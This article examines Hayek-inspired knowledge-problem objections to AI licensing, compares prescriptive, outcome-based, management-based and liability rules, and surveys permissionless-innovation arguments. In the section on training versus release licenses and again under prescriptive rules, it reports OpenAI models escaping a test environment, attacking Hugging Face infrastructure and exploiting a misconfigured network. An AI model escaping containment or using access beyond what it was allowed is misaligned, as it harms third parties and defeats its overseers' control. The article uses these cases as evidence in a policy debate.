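# Knowledge-problem objections to AI licensing and centralized safety regulation

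## What AI licensing is, and the other ways to write a safety rule

Under AI licensing, a company must get official permission before it trains or releases an AI model, the trained software behind products such as ChatGPT. The idea drew wide attention in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license the most capable systems and could revoke those licenses. Some economists, lawyers and technologists answer that no such agency could know enough to do the job. They draw on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the knowledge needed for good decisions is spread among many people and that no single authority can gather it. Economists call this the knowledge problem. These critics think licensing would freeze today's safety methods and protect today's leading firms.

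How much a regulator must know depends on the rule it administers. Licensing is one of several kinds of safety rule, and the others require the officials or judges who apply them to know quite different things.

### What a license permits

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) defines licensing regimes as those that authorize people or organizations to do something the law otherwise forbids. Doing it without a license is illegal, even if it would have been safe. Permission for a single model is also called "prior approval."

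A license usually imposes duties as well as granting permission. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of the airwaves, from 2013 to 2017, describes both functions in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). One of his examples is an English statute of 1552 that barred unlicensed sellers from running alehouses and made licensed publicans answerable for "abuses and disorders" on the premises.

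Registration is similar to licensing but much less demanding. A company that registers a model files some information and doesn't have to wait for approval, as a license applicant does. Guha and colleagues admit that the line is often blurry. Pesticide "registration" in the United States, for instance, is effectively licensing, because the Environmental Protection Agency weighs a product's costs and benefits in detail before approving it.

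Proposals for AI also differ in what the permission is for:

- A company. A 2023 bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have required "dominant" platforms, as measured by monthly users and sales, to hold a license to operate. Small firms would have fallen outside it, and OpenAI was itself fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT.
- A training run, meaning the long computation that produces a model. Researchers at OpenAI have argued that this may need a license of its own, because thieves can steal a model before its release and some developers never intend a wide release at all. The developer might have to show that it can prevent theft and that it assessed the risks before training began.
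- A release. Most proposals are of this type, including the framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published in 2023 and the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, 2026, in a package announced in a news release carried by Targeted News Service.
- A use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already works this way when it reviews software for a stated medical purpose. By August 2024 it had approved 950 medical devices that contain AI.

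Whether a license is required for training or for release affects which models it covers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, some 700 AI agents took part in the attack, and the model chiefly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. A license for training runs might have covered that model, but a license for releases would not have.

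### Before the harm and after it

Lawyers sort safety rules by when they take effect. A license applies before any harm occurs, because the developer may not proceed without it. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, applies afterward, when an injured person sues.

Most other rules fall between licensing and liability. A legislature writes them in advance, but the agency may check compliance at any point. It can inspect a developer before release, audit it every year, or fine it after a breach is discovered. Liability can also prevent harm, because a developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid causing it, if it can foresee the damage and will have the money to pay.

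### Four kinds of rule, applied to one model

Some AI models can read a program's code, find a flaw in it and write an attack that exploits the flaw. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws in their own software before anyone attacks. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, recounts how the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, set off the policy process that led to an executive order in June. Suppose a developer wants to sell access to such a model, and a criminal could use it to shut down a hospital's computers. A government could respond with any of four kinds of rule.

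A prescriptive rule names the method that the developer must use. For AI, it might require a filter of a specified design that blocks requests for attack code, and a test environment with no connection to the internet. To write a good rule of this kind, the regulator has to know which safeguard is best, even as models change, and that can be hard. Before the July 2026 breach, OpenAI had controls meant to isolate its models from the internet, but the models got around them. In September another internal model exploited a misconfigured network to gain limited access. OpenAI has since cut off live internet access during frontier training and added further layers of isolation (Lorica 2026, *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*). A regulator that had written the earlier controls into law would have prescribed a safeguard that failed. Lorica still thinks concrete requirements make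 sense in some areas, including the security of training environments, much of which he considers basic hygiene. Prescription is less risky when a precaution is old and well understood.

An outcome-based rule sets a result and leaves the method to the developer. For the hacking model, it might permit release only if testers using the model can break into no more than 1 percent of a fixed set of well-defended systems. The developer could meet that target by filtering requests, vetting customers, removing the skill in training, or using a method nobody has thought of yet. The regulator no longer needs to know which safeguard is best, but it does need to know how to measure the danger.

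Any regulator using even so simple a test must decide whose attacks to count and what baseline to compare them with. Let p₁ be the share of systems that the testers break into with the model, and p₀ the share that they could have broken into with ordinary tools. The model adds p₁ − p₀. Suppose expert testers break into 35 percent of systems with the model and 30 percent without it, while novices break into 20 percent with it and none without it. The model adds five percentage points for the experts and twenty for the novices, although the novices' score is lower.

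Other technologies have had longer to settle such questions. Guha and colleagues point to car crash tests, which work because they imitate real collisions. The makers of a general-purpose AI model, however, may not know its full range of uses when they build it. *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies* (2023) warns that outcome-based regulation of AI could end in catastrophe, partly because the field has no universally accepted benchmarks. That warning has most force where the harm is vague, since testers can at least check for a specific harm, such as whether a model can break into a particular system.

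Some outcome-based rules contain no number and only state a principle. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives a possible example: "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure," where "frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models. A principle this broad is easy to write and will not go out of date, but whoever applies it has to decide what counts as safe.

A management-based rule requires the developer to write, follow and update its own safety plan. The plan for the hacking model would state how the company will test for dangerous skills, who may have access, and what test results would stop the release. Coglianese and Crum (2025) favor this approach in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They consider fixed regulatory barriers unrealistic for AI and compare management-based rules to a leash, which restrains something while letting it move.

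Under a management-based rule, the regulator has to judge whether a company's safety plan is sound. This is easier than inventing a plan, because the company that built the model explains its reasoning and the regulator only has to look for flaws. It still takes skill, since a long and orderly plan can omit the one route by which the model escapes, and a regulator who knows much less than the developer may not notice. If the regulator checks only that a plan exists and that the company follows it, the rule requires very little knowledge to enforce but may then improve safety very little.

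Under liability, nobody has to approve anything beforehand. The developer sells the model, the criminal shuts down the hospital, and the hospital sues. The court must then determine who caused the harm and how much harm there was. The criminal is to blame but probably can't pay, so the remaining possible defendants are the developer, perhaps a second company that built a product on the model, and the firm that sold the hospital its faulty software. Lorica asks how a court can tell a problem in the model from a mistake by the company that deployed it, and how insurers could price such risks with so little history.

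The form of liability determines what else the court must know. Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so the judge or jury has to decide which precautions a careful developer would have taken. A regulator writing a prescriptive rule faces a similar question about which safeguard is best, but the court considers it for one accident, with the evidence available. Under strict liability, the court does not have to decide this, because the developer pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful.

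### A gate, not a method

A licensing law determines whether a developer needs permission, but the condition for getting it can be prescriptive, outcome-based or management-based. The agency could license the hacking model if the developer proves that it installed a particular filter (prescriptive), if the model gets a required test result (outcome-based), or if the agency's reviewers find the developer's safety plan convincing (management-based).

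Existing licenses show the same variety. Many occupational licenses are prescriptive and require set courses and examinations. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework leans toward management-based rules, since it would require applicants to maintain programs for risk management, data governance, pre-deployment testing and incident reporting. Wheeler gives the toy Tickle Me Elmo as an example of a product subject to an outcome-based rule. Because the toy gave off a weak radio signal, it had to meet FCC criteria that concerned its effects on other users of the airwaves, not its design. Wheeler opposes AI licensing and uses the toy to argue for standards that bind every developer, large or small. But a certificate that a manufacturer needs before selling a product is also a form of prior approval.

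Some papers classify licensing differently. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Clark and Hadfield say that licensing can be thought of as a form of prescriptive regulation. This is right in one sense, because the law requires developers to apply and wait for an answer, but that requirement doesn't specify how to make a model safe. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) treats licensing as often overlapping with risk regulation, especially where the license depends on reducing a risk or meeting a performance standard.

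An objection to prescribed methods is therefore not necessarily an objection to licensing. Someone who believes that no official can know the best safeguard against AI-assisted hacking has a strong case against a law that prescribes one, whether or not it also requires a license. That belief does not count in the same way against a license that depends on a test result. A critic of that license has to argue that the test is poor or that something is wrong with requiring a license at all.

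There is some basis for such an argument, because licensing requires decisions of its own. The agency has to decide which models need a license, and when an update changes a model so much that the developer must apply again. It also has to rule on each application before release, before it can see what people do with the model. These decisions are harder where the law sets no firm condition for granting a license. US officials decide on some licenses for otherwise prohibited financial transactions case by case, and similar discretion over AI would leave officials to weigh every consideration at once.

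A single law can also combine several instruments, and can assign the technical work to government or private bodies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals now before Congress, each of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release but would rely on independent verification organizations, which are government-approved private bodies that audit and certify developers. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies, add federal safety standards, and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The FRONTIER Act also relies on independent verification organizations and contains no binding federal safety standards.

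### The law in December 2026

No US statute requires a license for an AI model. Congress has passed none of the three proposals. Nor has it passed a Senate draft, reported in September by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that would also override state AI laws. The June executive order disclaims any mandatory licensing, although the Center for American Progress argues that the administration's later control of releases amounts to licensing in practice. California, New York and Illinois have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier developers, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. Illinois was the first of the three to require a yearly outside audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, but the requirement does not begin until January 2028, according to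 Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In the European Union, the AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and only the European Commission enforces them. The newest US federal step is a voluntary agreement with the White House in which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

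## Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge, applied to AI safety

All these laws and bills rely on an agency, an auditor or a court to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. The knowledge problem is a reason to doubt that anyone in government can do this. The economist Friedrich Hayek developed it as an argument against central planning, in which a state authority decides what an economy will produce and how. Applying it to AI safety takes extra steps, a few of which are doubtful.

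### Hayek's four texts

In the 1930s, economists described a market as in equilibrium when everyone's plans fit together and nobody has a reason to change them. In an example from Hayek's *Economics and Knowledge* (1937), brickmakers and plumbers prepare materials for a certain number of houses while buyers save up to purchase them, and the plans fit if everyone is preparing for the same number. Economists usually derived equilibrium by assuming that everybody already knew everything relevant. Hayek thought they had skipped the main problem of explaining how people who each hold only bits of knowledge can bring about a result that a planner could produce only by knowing it all. He called this the problem of the "division of knowledge" and considered it at least as important as the division of labor.

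Prices were a large part of Hayek's answer. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he asked readers to suppose that tin has become scarce, because a source of supply has failed or someone has found a new use for it. The price rises, so manufacturers use less tin or switch to substitutes, which then become scarcer too. Hardly any of the people who adjust need to know why tin became scarce. A planner who wanted the same result would have to find out who uses tin, for what, and how easily each user could do without it.

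In the same essay Hayek distinguished scientific knowledge, meaning knowledge of general rules, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place." Examples of the second kind are knowing that a machine is standing idle or that a ship is about to sail half empty. Hayek argued that such facts cannot reach a central authority as statistics, because a statistician has to lump together items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter to the decision. He concluded that a planner has to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot."

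In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (a 1968 lecture that appeared in English in 2002), Hayek also argued that competing firms find out which goods people want and who can make them cheaply, facts that would remain unknown or unused without competition. He compared this to a contest, which people hold only when they don't know who will win. He added that a person's own mix of skills is mostly not something they could "recite in detail or report to a government agency."

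Hayek's Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), explains why better economic science would not remove the difficulty. The outcome of a market depends on many individual facts and how they are connected. Hayek compared it to a ball game between players of roughly equal skill. An observer who knew the state of every player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at each moment could probably predict the result, but nobody can find all that out. Someone who knows the rules can still predict what kinds of moves the players will make. Hayek concluded that policymakers should provide good conditions for growth, as gardeners do, rather than try to shape society as a craftsman shapes an object.

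### Three separate claims

These texts contain three claims about knowledge, and each would cause a regulator a different kind of trouble.

The dispersal claim is that the relevant knowledge exists but is scattered among many people. In the case of the AI model that can write attacks on hospital computers, each hospital's technicians know which of their machines run software too old to repair. A regulator could learn this by asking, but it would have to ask thousands of hospitals and keep asking as the machines changed.

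The tacit-knowledge claim is that people cannot fully put some of what they know into words. The term comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, but Hayek's remark about skills makes much the same point. A tester who has spent a year tricking AI models into misbehaving may sense which line of questioning will work before she can explain why. She couldn't write this down on a form, but the regulator could still hire her or watch what she manages to do.

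The discovery claim is that some knowledge does not exist until people try things. Before a model's release, perhaps nobody knows the trick that criminals will later use to get past its filters. Questionnaires won't reveal it, and hiring the best tester in the industry may not either.

Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, distinguishes two things that free markets are supposed to do best: using the knowledge scattered through society and creating new knowledge through innovation. Evidence that markets do one well is not evidence that they do the other well, since the price of tin, for example, can efficiently spread news of a shortage without anyone inventing anything.

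### The argument in steps

Applied to AI, the case against licensing runs as follows:

1. To decide well whether a developer may release a model, and with what safeguards, an agency must know how people will use the model, what could go wrong, and what each safeguard would cost the users. This is a premise about the decision itself and depends on none of the three claims.
2. That knowledge is scattered among developers, the businesses that build products on their models, and the public. This is the dispersal claim.
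3. Many of the people who have the knowledge cannot put all of it into words, so the agency can't get it by demanding reports. This is the tacit-knowledge claim.
4. Some of the knowledge does not exist yet, and people will acquire it only by releasing different models with different safeguards and seeing what happens. This is the discovery claim.
5. An agency that decides before release therefore lacks much of the knowledge it needs. Each of the three claims gives this step some support. The discovery claim gives the most, because it would apply even to an agency with unlimited staff.
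6. Developers who are free to release models, and who lose money when they choose badly, will use and discover more of the knowledge than the agency would. This step depends on the dispersal and discovery claims. It also depends on an assumption that is not among the three, namely that the cost of a bad choice falls on the developer who made it.

Conclusion: licensing will produce worse decisions about AI safety than leaving releases to the developers.

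Without step 6, the argument shows only that the agency is ignorant, and the developer may be just as ignorant. In the 1968 lecture, Hayek called it unfair to judge a market against an ideal that nobody knows how to reach, and proposed judging it against other available methods. One alternative he mentioned was an economy in which people need the authorities' permission to produce a good, which is close to licensing. By the same reasoning, licensing agencies shouldn't have to match an ideal either. A critic has to show that an agency would do worse than developers deciding alone, not just that it would make mistakes.

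Hayek's argument is hard to test. He conceded that when we don't know the facts in advance, we can't measure how many competition has found. We can only check whether societies that rely on competition discover more than others do, and he thought history emphatically showed that they do. That record covers whole economies over long periods, so it is weak evidence about whether a few weeks of review before the release of a hacking model would do more harm than good.

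Step 1 is also weaker than it looks. It applies to a license that prescribes a particular filter, but if the license depends on a break-in test, the agency needs to know much less about how each safeguard would burden users.

### How critics make the argument today

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026), a law review article, gives a full version of the argument for AI, using self-driving cars to show how much a lawmaker would have to know. Some of this knowledge is scientific, such as what cameras, radar and laser sensors can detect and how the software makes decisions. Lawmakers would also need to know how people in different communities treat traffic norms, how much risk each person will accept, how each weighs safety against convenience, and what the local roads and weather are like. Dickinson holds that nobody could gather this second kind of knowledge even in principle, because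 people often don't know what they want until they have to choose. His example is deciding how much fire insurance to buy for his new house.

The insurance example is convincing because the homeowner bears most of the consequences. Self-driving cars are a harder case because a pedestrian hit by one had no part in choosing how cautious it would be. Car buyers' choices are therefore no evidence of how much risk pedestrians will accept. Local conditions are a better example for Dickinson, since a single national rule about how such cars must drive in snow would very likely suit some towns badly.

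Dickinson's other main example is alcohol. Health advice has shifted from treating moderate drinking as good for the heart, to stressing the risk of cancer, to doubting that it has any benefit. He asks what hope there is of writing wise laws about generative AI if researchers cannot settle this question after at least a century of interest. He fears that legislators will turn temporary guesses into rules and punish anyone who departs from them.

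Alcohol shows that experts can remain unsure for a very long time, but it is a poor example of dispersed knowledge. No drinker knows what a daily glass of wine is doing to his liver, and free experiment by millions of drinkers over thousands of years has not produced the answer. If anyone finds it, medical researchers probably will. A government can also ban drunk driving without knowing whether a daily glass is healthy. Similarly, an agency might be able to establish that one model lets novices hack into hospitals without knowing whether AI does more good than harm overall.

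The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a US research center, makes a broader claim in *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* (2026), its response to the June executive order. ICLE criticizes the whole dispute over whether Washington or the states should regulate AI, arguing that neither has the knowledge "to determine what AI should become." That would be a serious objection to a government plan for the industry, but most safety proposals don't try to determine what AI should become. For example, a law that keeps a model off the market until it passes a security test doesn't tell developers what to build. ICLE also predicts that politics would steadily turn limited oversight into extensive control. This could happen even if regulators knew a great deal, so the prediction needs separate evidence about how governments behave.

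Marinho (2025), in *A arrogância fatal da regulação da inteligência artificial* ("The fatal conceit of regulating artificial intelligence"), traces the AI supply chain from lithium mines in Chile and Australia through chip factories in Taiwan to the finished products, and concludes that no central authority could know enough to regulate every stage efficiently. That is surely right, but an agency can judge a finished model without knowing how to refine lithium, just as a building inspector can judge a beam without knowing how to run a steel mill. Marinho's argument is stronger for the last stage, where companies fit AI into products such as medical diagnosis systems, because each use raises its own problems and a general regulator will miss some of them.

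Dean Ball relies mainly on the discovery claim. Ball contributed to the Trump administration's AI strategy as a White House staff member, and he was about to join OpenAI when he published *What Should Be Done* in June 2026. In it, he argues that people can learn what good AI safety practice looks like only through real-world experience, just as nobody could have invented today's cybersecurity industry when software was new. His example is Anthropic's Fable model, which the company first released with very tight restrictions in some areas. Ball disliked several of the restrictions but thought it prudent to start cautiously. He believes large-scale public use would have shown Anthropic how to make the model more useful without making it less safe, but the government had the model withdrawn from the public before that could happen.

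This claim is more specific and more plausible than the others. A developer can write a filter that blocks requests for attack code, but only real use will show how often it also blocks a hospital technician trying to repair her own system. Public use is a worse way to learn about rare disasters, since months of it may reveal nothing about them.

Ball favors independent verification organizations for the largest developers, and he allows that the government could require a developer to obtain certification from one in order to operate, which would effectively be a license. He also thinks the government has the best knowledge of some threats, including foreign hackers who try to break into AI companies. So a person can accept that safety knowledge comes from experience and still favor some form of official permission.

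### The safety rules Hayek accepted

Hayek opposed the planning of production but left room for safety rules. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek (1944) argued that competition rules out some kinds of government coercion and is compatible with others. A government could ban certain poisonous substances or require special precautions in their use, limit working hours, and require sanitary arrangements in workplaces. The only question in each case was whether the benefits exceeded the costs. He added that some form of regulation has to replace prices where they do not give proper guidance, as when smoke from a factory harms its neighbors.

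In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek wrote that a free society could have general rules about methods of production, provided that they applied to everyone in the same line of activity. He expected such rules to be wise only in exceptional cases, because they restrict experiment and usually raise costs. He would also accept licenses for some trades, such as selling poisons or firearms, if anyone who met the stated requirements had a right to a license and could enforce that right in court when officials refused. He objected to officials granting or withholding permission at their own discretion.

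Hayek might accept, in principle, an AI license that depends on a published test and carries a right of appeal, but he would not accept one whose requirements nobody can find out. Ball made this complaint about the US government's control of releases in June 2026, saying that even the administration did not know what a company had to do to get a model approved.

Hayek preferred general rules partly because of the knowledge problem. He argued that legislators should write rules that will be useful to people they don't know, "in circumstances which cannot be foreseen in detail." Makovi's *The Freedom of the Prices* connects this idea of the rule of law with Hayek's theory of prices, and draws implications for modern regulation that commands particular conduct. So although Hayek allowed for safety rules, he would not necessarily have endorsed every one. He could still have thought it foolish,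 for example, to require every AI developer to use the same design of filter, even though such a law would be general in form.

Critics today can object to more regulation than Hayek did, but they can't rely on his authority alone to do so. They have to explain why AI is different from poisons, which he accepted regulating.

### Harm to people outside the sale

In Hayek's tin example, everyone who wants tin has to pay for it, so the shortage affects what they all do. But the price of an AI model does not include the damage done when a criminal uses it to attack a hospital, which may never have bought anything from the developer.

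Suppose a safeguard would cost the developer $2 million and reduce the expected harm to hospitals by $30 million, so it is clearly worth having. Let s be the share of the harm that the developer expects to bear itself, through lawsuits or lost business. The safeguard then saves the developer $30 million × s, so a developer that cares only about profit will install it only if 30s > 2, or s is more than 1/15 (about 7 percent). If the share is smaller, the developer will leave the safeguard out even if it knows everything about the danger, because installing it would lose money.

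The example also weakens the discovery claim, because competing firms look for profitable improvements. Customers complain when a filter blocks harmless requests, so developers have good reason to look for filters that make fewer such mistakes. They have much less reason to look for cheaper ways to protect hospitals that are not their customers. Competition may therefore fail to find those ways, even if it is an excellent method of discovery in general.

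Marinho replies that reputation and competition reward companies for being safe, and that ordinary liability law already deals with harm after it occurs. Reputation does have some effect, since a bank will hesitate to buy from a developer whose last model caused a disaster. But this works only if people can tell whose model was responsible, and a criminal who uses a model has good reason to hide which one.

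A regulator that wanted to require the safeguard would still have to estimate both the $2 million and the $30 million, using figures from developers and hospitals that have reasons to exaggerate. Liability would instead leave developers to work out which safeguards are worth the money. Harm to outsiders is therefore a good reason for government to act, but the knowledge problem is still relevant to how it should act.

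### Whether a few developers count as "dispersed"

Hayek was describing an economy of millions of people, but very few companies train the most capable AI models. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses this fact to turn Hayek's argument into a case for regulation. Writing for Project Syndicate, Acemoglu (2023) reads Hayek as a defender of decentralization in general, whether the central authority is a government or something else. He observed that Google and Microsoft, whose business is centralizing information, were leading generative AI, and that a large share of humanity might end up getting its information from the same model. Anyone who wants knowledge to stay decentralized may then have to support regulation.

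Hayek's writing gives this reply some support. In 1974 he said that competition produces its usual results only among "a fairly large number of acting persons." In 1945 he described a halfway house between central planning and competition, in which the state hands planning to organized industries. He called it monopoly and observed that few people like it when they see it. A large company is also planned from the inside. Hayek argued in 1968 that in any organization, only the managers' knowledge affects management decisions. That describes a frontier developer fairly well, since a small group of executives decides what to train and when to release it.

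Acemoglu's reply does not establish that licensing is the remedy. He was mainly worried about monopoly, online outrage and damage to democracy, and he does not propose licensing models in his column. If licensing shut out new companies, it would worsen the concentration he complains about. His reply works best against people who invoke Hayek to reject every kind of regulation.

Defenders of the companies can also argue that markets correct a firm's mistakes but not an agency's. Davidson (2024), in *The Economic Institutions of Artificial Intelligence*, follows earlier economists in holding that planning inside a company is workable only because outside markets supply it with prices. A developer that misjudges what people want will lose customers to a rival, while an agency that misjudges a model has no customers or rivals. But losing customers corrects only the mistakes that customers notice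 and care about, which may not include dangers to other people.

How dispersed the knowledge is also depends on what the license is for. Thousands of businesses adapt AI models to their own work, so a regulator that had to approve each use would face something like the problem Hayek described. One that licensed only the largest training runs could talk to every company involved. Only six companies signed the recent agreement with the White House on outside auditors, and one of them, Nvidia, is known mainly for its chips.

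Hayek's argument applies less to some kinds of knowledge than to others. Testers can establish by experiment whether a given model can break into a well-defended computer system, and they can repeat the experiment to check the result. This is much closer to scientific knowledge than to the local knowledge Hayek emphasized, such as which ship has space on board. Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge, although someone would have to choose them well. Whether the experts work for the government or only for the developers is a separate question. For local knowledge, the experts would have no such advantage. They would be no better placed, for example, to know what a safeguard would cost a small clinic in a particular town.

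Rapid change makes the experts' job harder. Hayek thought that economic problems arise only because circumstances change, and that planning would be much easier if a plan could stay fixed for years. Plans for AI can't stay fixed that long, and Ball thought that a safety standard written in June 2026 might be irrelevant by September. Even a scientifically sound test result can describe a model that the developer has since replaced.

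### Whether a regulator could use AI to escape the problem

Some people think that enough computing power, or good enough AI, would give a central authority the knowledge that Hayek said it lacked. Hayek granted in his Nobel lecture that a computer could easily do the calculations once someone had collected all the particular facts. Much of what an AI regulator wants to know is already on computers, including test results, training records and users' conversations, and AI can read far more of it than any human staff could. Ball expects AI to help auditors watch developers continuously. But Hayek thought the real difficulty was finding out the facts in the first place, and critics of the idea start from there. Davidson argues that AI can process information but cannot supply knowledge that arises only when people act in a particular situation, and Dickinson thinks that no central decision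 maker could get around this, however advanced its AI. Acemoglu also doubts that AI could replace the market's knowledge, and adds that knowledge would not make a central authority benevolent. He points out that Stalin knew enough about Ukraine's grain in the early 1930s, and used the knowledge to take as much of it as possible while millions starved. These objections are strong against planning a whole economy, because AI cannot collect choices that people have not yet made. A safety agency needs to know much less than a central planner. Its AI systems could try thousands of attacks on a new model before release and find weaknesses that otherwise only criminals would have found, but they could not predict everything that millions of people would do with the model.

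## Permissionless innovation and the limits of trial and error

Hayek's argument is about who has the knowledge to judge a new model. Sometimes nobody does, not even the developer, and lawmakers still have to decide whether the model can be sold in the meantime. Permissionless innovation would allow the sale, since it lets people try new technology without prior approval and leaves governments to deal with harms as they appear. Its defenders go beyond Hayek by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop a technology and by counting the benefits people lose while a safe product is held back for approval.

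### Becoming safer by taking risks

Much of the theory comes from *Searching for Safety* (1988), in which the Berkeley political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted two strategies for dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting and preventing harm, while resilience means learning from harm after it occurs and recovering in better shape. He thought resilience was usually better, though he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. He called anticipation "a mode of control by a central mind" (quoted in *Carrying the Fire*), a phrase Hayek could easily have written.

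Wildavsky and Wildavsky point out in *Risk and Safety* that anticipation requires a government to know what the harm will be, how probable it is, and whether an effective remedy exists. Resilience requires less foresight but more resources, such as wealth, skill and organization, which people can apply to problems nobody predicted. A hospital with good backups and a practiced emergency plan can recover from an attack whether the criminal used an American model, a foreign one or no AI at all, while an agency that blocks one model protects the hospital only from that model.

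Wildavsky also held that the same things produce both safety and danger, so a government that suppresses a risky technology also suppresses whatever safety it would have brought. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), a review of the book, the sociologist James Short explains and criticizes this reasoning. Wildavsky thought a system as a whole stays safe only if its parts take risks and some of them fail. He mocked the alternative as "trial without error," a policy of allowing an experiment only when everyone knows beforehand that it will do no harm. His own test was whether a technology does more good than harm overall.

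Economic growth can also improve safety indirectly, because richer people tend to live longer. Wildavsky and Wildavsky cite an estimate that a 15 percent raise does as much for the safety of a 45-year-old factory worker as removing every hazard from his workplace. If that is even roughly right, a rule that slows growth can cause deaths that the regulator never counts. The estimate may overstate the effect, since good health also helps people earn more. It also concerns ordinary risks, and wealth does much less to protect people from a disaster that destroys the economy.

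Wildavsky did accept anticipation where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. If they have only one of these kinds of knowledge, he still wanted more resilience and less anticipation, because a badly aimed precaution may do more harm than good. In practice, though, he was slow to find exceptions. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant refuted his thesis that "no risk is the highest risk of all." He thought mistakes and accidents showed that risk is a part of life.

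Short accepted that people learn much of what they know about safety by using things, but he thought Wildavsky took the point too far. Wildavsky reasoned that since society keeps getting safer while adopting new technologies, those technologies must do more good than harm. Short replied that some of the improvement came from scientists and governments looking for hazards, for example by monitoring public health. He also thought Wildavsky said too little about fairness, because the people who suffer from an error are often not the people who gain from the trial.

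Another difficulty, which bears directly on AI, is that spreading risk among many parts works only if the parts fail independently, as Short noted, and in tightly connected systems they often don't. If ten thousand businesses rely on one model, a single flaw can affect all of them at once. Wildavsky himself recommended sampling the unknown "in small doses." Releasing a powerful model to a few hundred vetted customers fits his theory much better than releasing it to the whole public at once, and the theory doesn't require that the developer alone choose the size of the release.

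### The burden of proof

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who has worked at the Mercatus Center and the R Street Institute, both US research centers, turned this outlook into a default rule for law. His book *Permissionless Innovation* (Mercatus Center, 2014) defends that rule. He argues that if fear of hypothetical worst cases guides policy at every turn, there will be less innovation and society will learn less. In a short brief on the same theme, he adds that living in constant fear of the worst cases keeps people from ever seeing the best ones.

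In a later book, *Evasive Entrepreneurs* (2020), he compared the rule to the presumption of innocence. He wrote that innovators should generally be considered "innocent until proven guilty" and be free to experiment unless "a compelling reason exists" to stop them (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2025).

The burden of proof matters when the evidence is unclear. Suppose two teams test the model that can write attacks on hospital computers. One finds that it gives novices a dangerous new ability, and the other finds that it gives them almost nothing beyond what ordinary tools provide. On the same evidence, a licensing rule would make the developer wait until it can satisfy the agency, while Thierer's rule would let it sell the model until somebody proves the danger.

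Courts presume innocence because most people think it worse to punish an innocent person than to let a guilty one go. The comparison therefore helps Thierer only where holding back a safe model is worse than releasing a harmful one. This is very likely true for most software, since a bad app annoys its users and the maker fixes it. It is much less obvious for a model that might let novices shut down hospitals. Criminal law also judges acts that have already occurred. When most countries decide who may drive a car, they put the burden of proof on learners, who must pass a test.

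Thierer's side tends to describe the opposing view in its most extreme form. A Mercatus Center document defines the precautionary principle as the belief that innovations should wait until their developers can show that they will cause no harm of any kind, even to norms and traditions. Hardly any new product could meet that standard, but the licensing bills now before Congress don't set it. Neither does the version San Francisco adopted in 2003, which says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is not enough reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible damage. Wildavsky and Wildavsky, who attack the San Francisco version, make the better objection that supporters of a precaution often assume it does no damage, when they ought to compare its harms with its benefits.

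Permissionless innovation is less absolute than its name suggests. Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* allows for testing, certification and some regulation, provided that the burden of proof stays on those who want restrictions. It also quotes Thierer's remark that strict precaution would have banned planes, trains and automobiles, all of which became safe through constant trial and error. But aviation has depended on prior approval as well as trial and error, since governments now require manufacturers to certify a new airliner before it carries passengers. Early plane crashes also killed dozens of people at most, and investigators could study the wreckage before the next design flew.

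Thierer has applied the argument to AI licensing. TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reports two of his objections: that catching unlicensed developers would take "Orwellian" levels of surveillance, and that other countries, particularly China, might not follow the same rules. Both objections are about enforcement, so they would stand even if the licensing agency knew everything about the models developers submitted to it. How much surveillance licensing needs depends largely on what it covers, because a government can find a giant data center far more easily than a programmer with a few chips.

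### Licensing as a danger in itself

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made a different case against licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, published in July 2023 (Howard, 2023). He argues that a powerful model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, and that nobody can guarantee such a device will never do harm. A regulator that insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and let people use it only through a restricted service, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. The company's staff would still have the full version, as would anyone who stole it, and theft is tempting because a trained model is a file of numbers that is easy to copy.

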